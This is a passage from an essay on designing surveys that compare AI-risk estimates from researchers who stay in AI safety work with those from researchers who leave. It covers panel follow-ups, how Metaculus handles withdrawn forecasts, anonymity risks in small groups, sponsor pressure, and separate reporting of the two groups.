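The unit could also compare each person's answers from year to year to distinguish changes of mind from departures and to identify people who left without ever having believed the danger was high.

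It has weaknesses of its own:

- The last estimate on file may be out of date. A researcher who answers "15 per cent" in January, loses confidence in March and leaves in August will go down as a believer.
- She gave that estimate while she still depended on the field, so she may have been less frank than she would be a year after leaving.
- People who are losing interest may stop answering before they resign. If they do, the panel loses the doubters it most needs, and the 16 replies out of 20 in the example would be too optimistic.
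- Someone who remembers last year's answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

The unit can reduce the first two problems by asking each member again when she leaves and a year later. A panel would need several years to collect enough departures to analyse, and it can't cover people who have already left. A one-off survey is the only option for them, despite the trouble with memory. The organisers could ask for each person's current estimate and the one she remembers having when she left, and report the two separately. Some leavers will have stated a probability in an old forum post or e-mail, which the organisers can use to check how far memories have drifted.

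### Could a forecasting platform keep the record?

Forecasting platforms already store dated probabilities on carefully worded questions. On Metaculus, anyone with an account can forecast, and the site combines each person's latest forecast into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast from its current figure if the forecaster hasn't updated or reaffirmed it for 10 per cent of the question's lifetime. It sends a reminder first, and users can change the percentage. An unattended forecast would last about five weeks on a question open for a year, but more than seven years on a question about extinction that opened in 2026 and closed at the end of 2099. A doubter who lost interest in the extinction question would therefore still count towards the figure for years, though with less and less weight as others updated.

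When a forecaster on Metaculus withdraws a forecast, it drops out of the current Community Prediction, but the earlier values don't change. Metaculus explains this with three imaginary forecasters. Alex says 80 per cent, Bailey says 60 and Cedar says 20, so the median is 60. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and on the fourth the Community Prediction falls to 50, though neither Alex nor Cedar has changed their mind. Doubters leaving the community of 100 have the same effect, but here the chart still shows 60 for the third day, so anyone can look up what the group thought while Bailey belonged to it.

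An AI safety survey could copy this by publishing the current members' average next to an average that includes everyone's last recorded estimate, with its date. As a smaller precaution, it could also keep last year's average off the questionnaire. Metaculus similarly hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones too much.

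Metaculus would be a poor substitute for the survey. People choose which questions to answer, and an account doesn't show whether its owner has ever worked in AI safety. Forecasters are scored only once the outcome is known, so those who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to receive their scores, and those who doubted it would have to wait until 2100. A private question might suit a small institute, since its creator can invite up to 19 others, but the institute would still have to persuade people who leave to keep forecasting.

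### Old knowledge, small groups and unhappy sponsors

Stayers may object that a leaver's opinion becomes outdated. Someone who left in 2021 has never done safety research on the models released since, and may not have read a technical paper in years. The organisers can publish results by year of departure, ask how closely each person still follows the subject, and, where a panel has recorded it, rely on the last estimate each person gave as a member.

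How quickly an opinion becomes outdated also depends on the reason for it. A leaver who thought the risk was low because AI systems couldn't complete an hour's work unaided should probably reconsider. One who thought governments would step in before things went badly wrong might still have a reasonable argument. Stayers can hold outdated views too, particularly those who settled on an estimate ten years ago and have repeated it since.

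Small numbers threaten anonymity here, as they do in exit interviews. Couper and colleagues describe how someone could match an anonymous record with another file that has some of the same details and a name. If the results mention a leaver who joined a bank in 2024 after three years at an institute in Oxford, a reader may be able to find her on LinkedIn in a few minutes.

Averages can also reveal one person's answer. Suppose the unit reports a mean of 7.2 per cent for ten leavers, then a mean of 12.0 the next year, after one more has replied. The total has risen from 72 to 132, so the new person answered 60 per cent, and everyone may know who left that year. If the unit had rounded the means to 7 and 12, an outsider could work out her answer only to within about ten points. Waiting for another ten replies would protect her better, but it would delay comparisons between smaller groups, such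 as former interpretability researchers and former policy staff, until each had enough replies.

A sponsor may not like what the survey finds. A foundation that has put a great deal of money into AI safety might be embarrassed to report that the people it used to fund give an average estimate of 7 per cent, while those it funds now average 24. It could delay the results or push to change the definition of a former member. To make this harder, the unit could publish its questionnaire, definitions and planned analysis before sending any invitations, and insist on a contract that lets it release the results on a fixed date. Joint funding from a foundation that takes the danger seriously and one that doubts it would also help, if the two could agree on the wording. A sponsor could still refuse to pay for another round, which would end a panel, so the unit should ask for several years' funding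 at the start.

### Reporting leavers beside stayers

Once the survey is finished, the organisers could simply merge everyone into one average, but this would hide a judgement. Weighting for non-response settles how many people each reply represents. How much anyone should trust a leaver's estimate compared with a stayer's is a separate question, and the survey can't answer it. The organisers can report the two groups separately:

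| Group | People | Replies | Mean estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 80 | 80 | 23.8% | 15% |
| Leavers | 20 | 10 | 7.2% | 2% |

They can then show how a combined figure changes with the reader's trust in the leavers. If the ten silent leavers resemble those who replied, the combined mean is 20.5 per cent when each leaver counts as much as each stayer, 22.0 when each leaver counts half as much, and 23.8 when leavers don't count at all. So in this example, how much the reader trusts leavers changes the mean by at most 3.3 points. A funder whose decision would be the same anywhere between 20 and 24 per cent doesn't need to settle that question.

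The 13-point difference between the medians might be more useful to the wider field than any combined figure, because it would show researchers a disagreement to look into. They could read the leavers' reasons, separate those that new evidence has made outdated from those that still stand, and ask some leavers to argue their case in more detail. If the medians turned out to be close, researchers could worry less about who had left.
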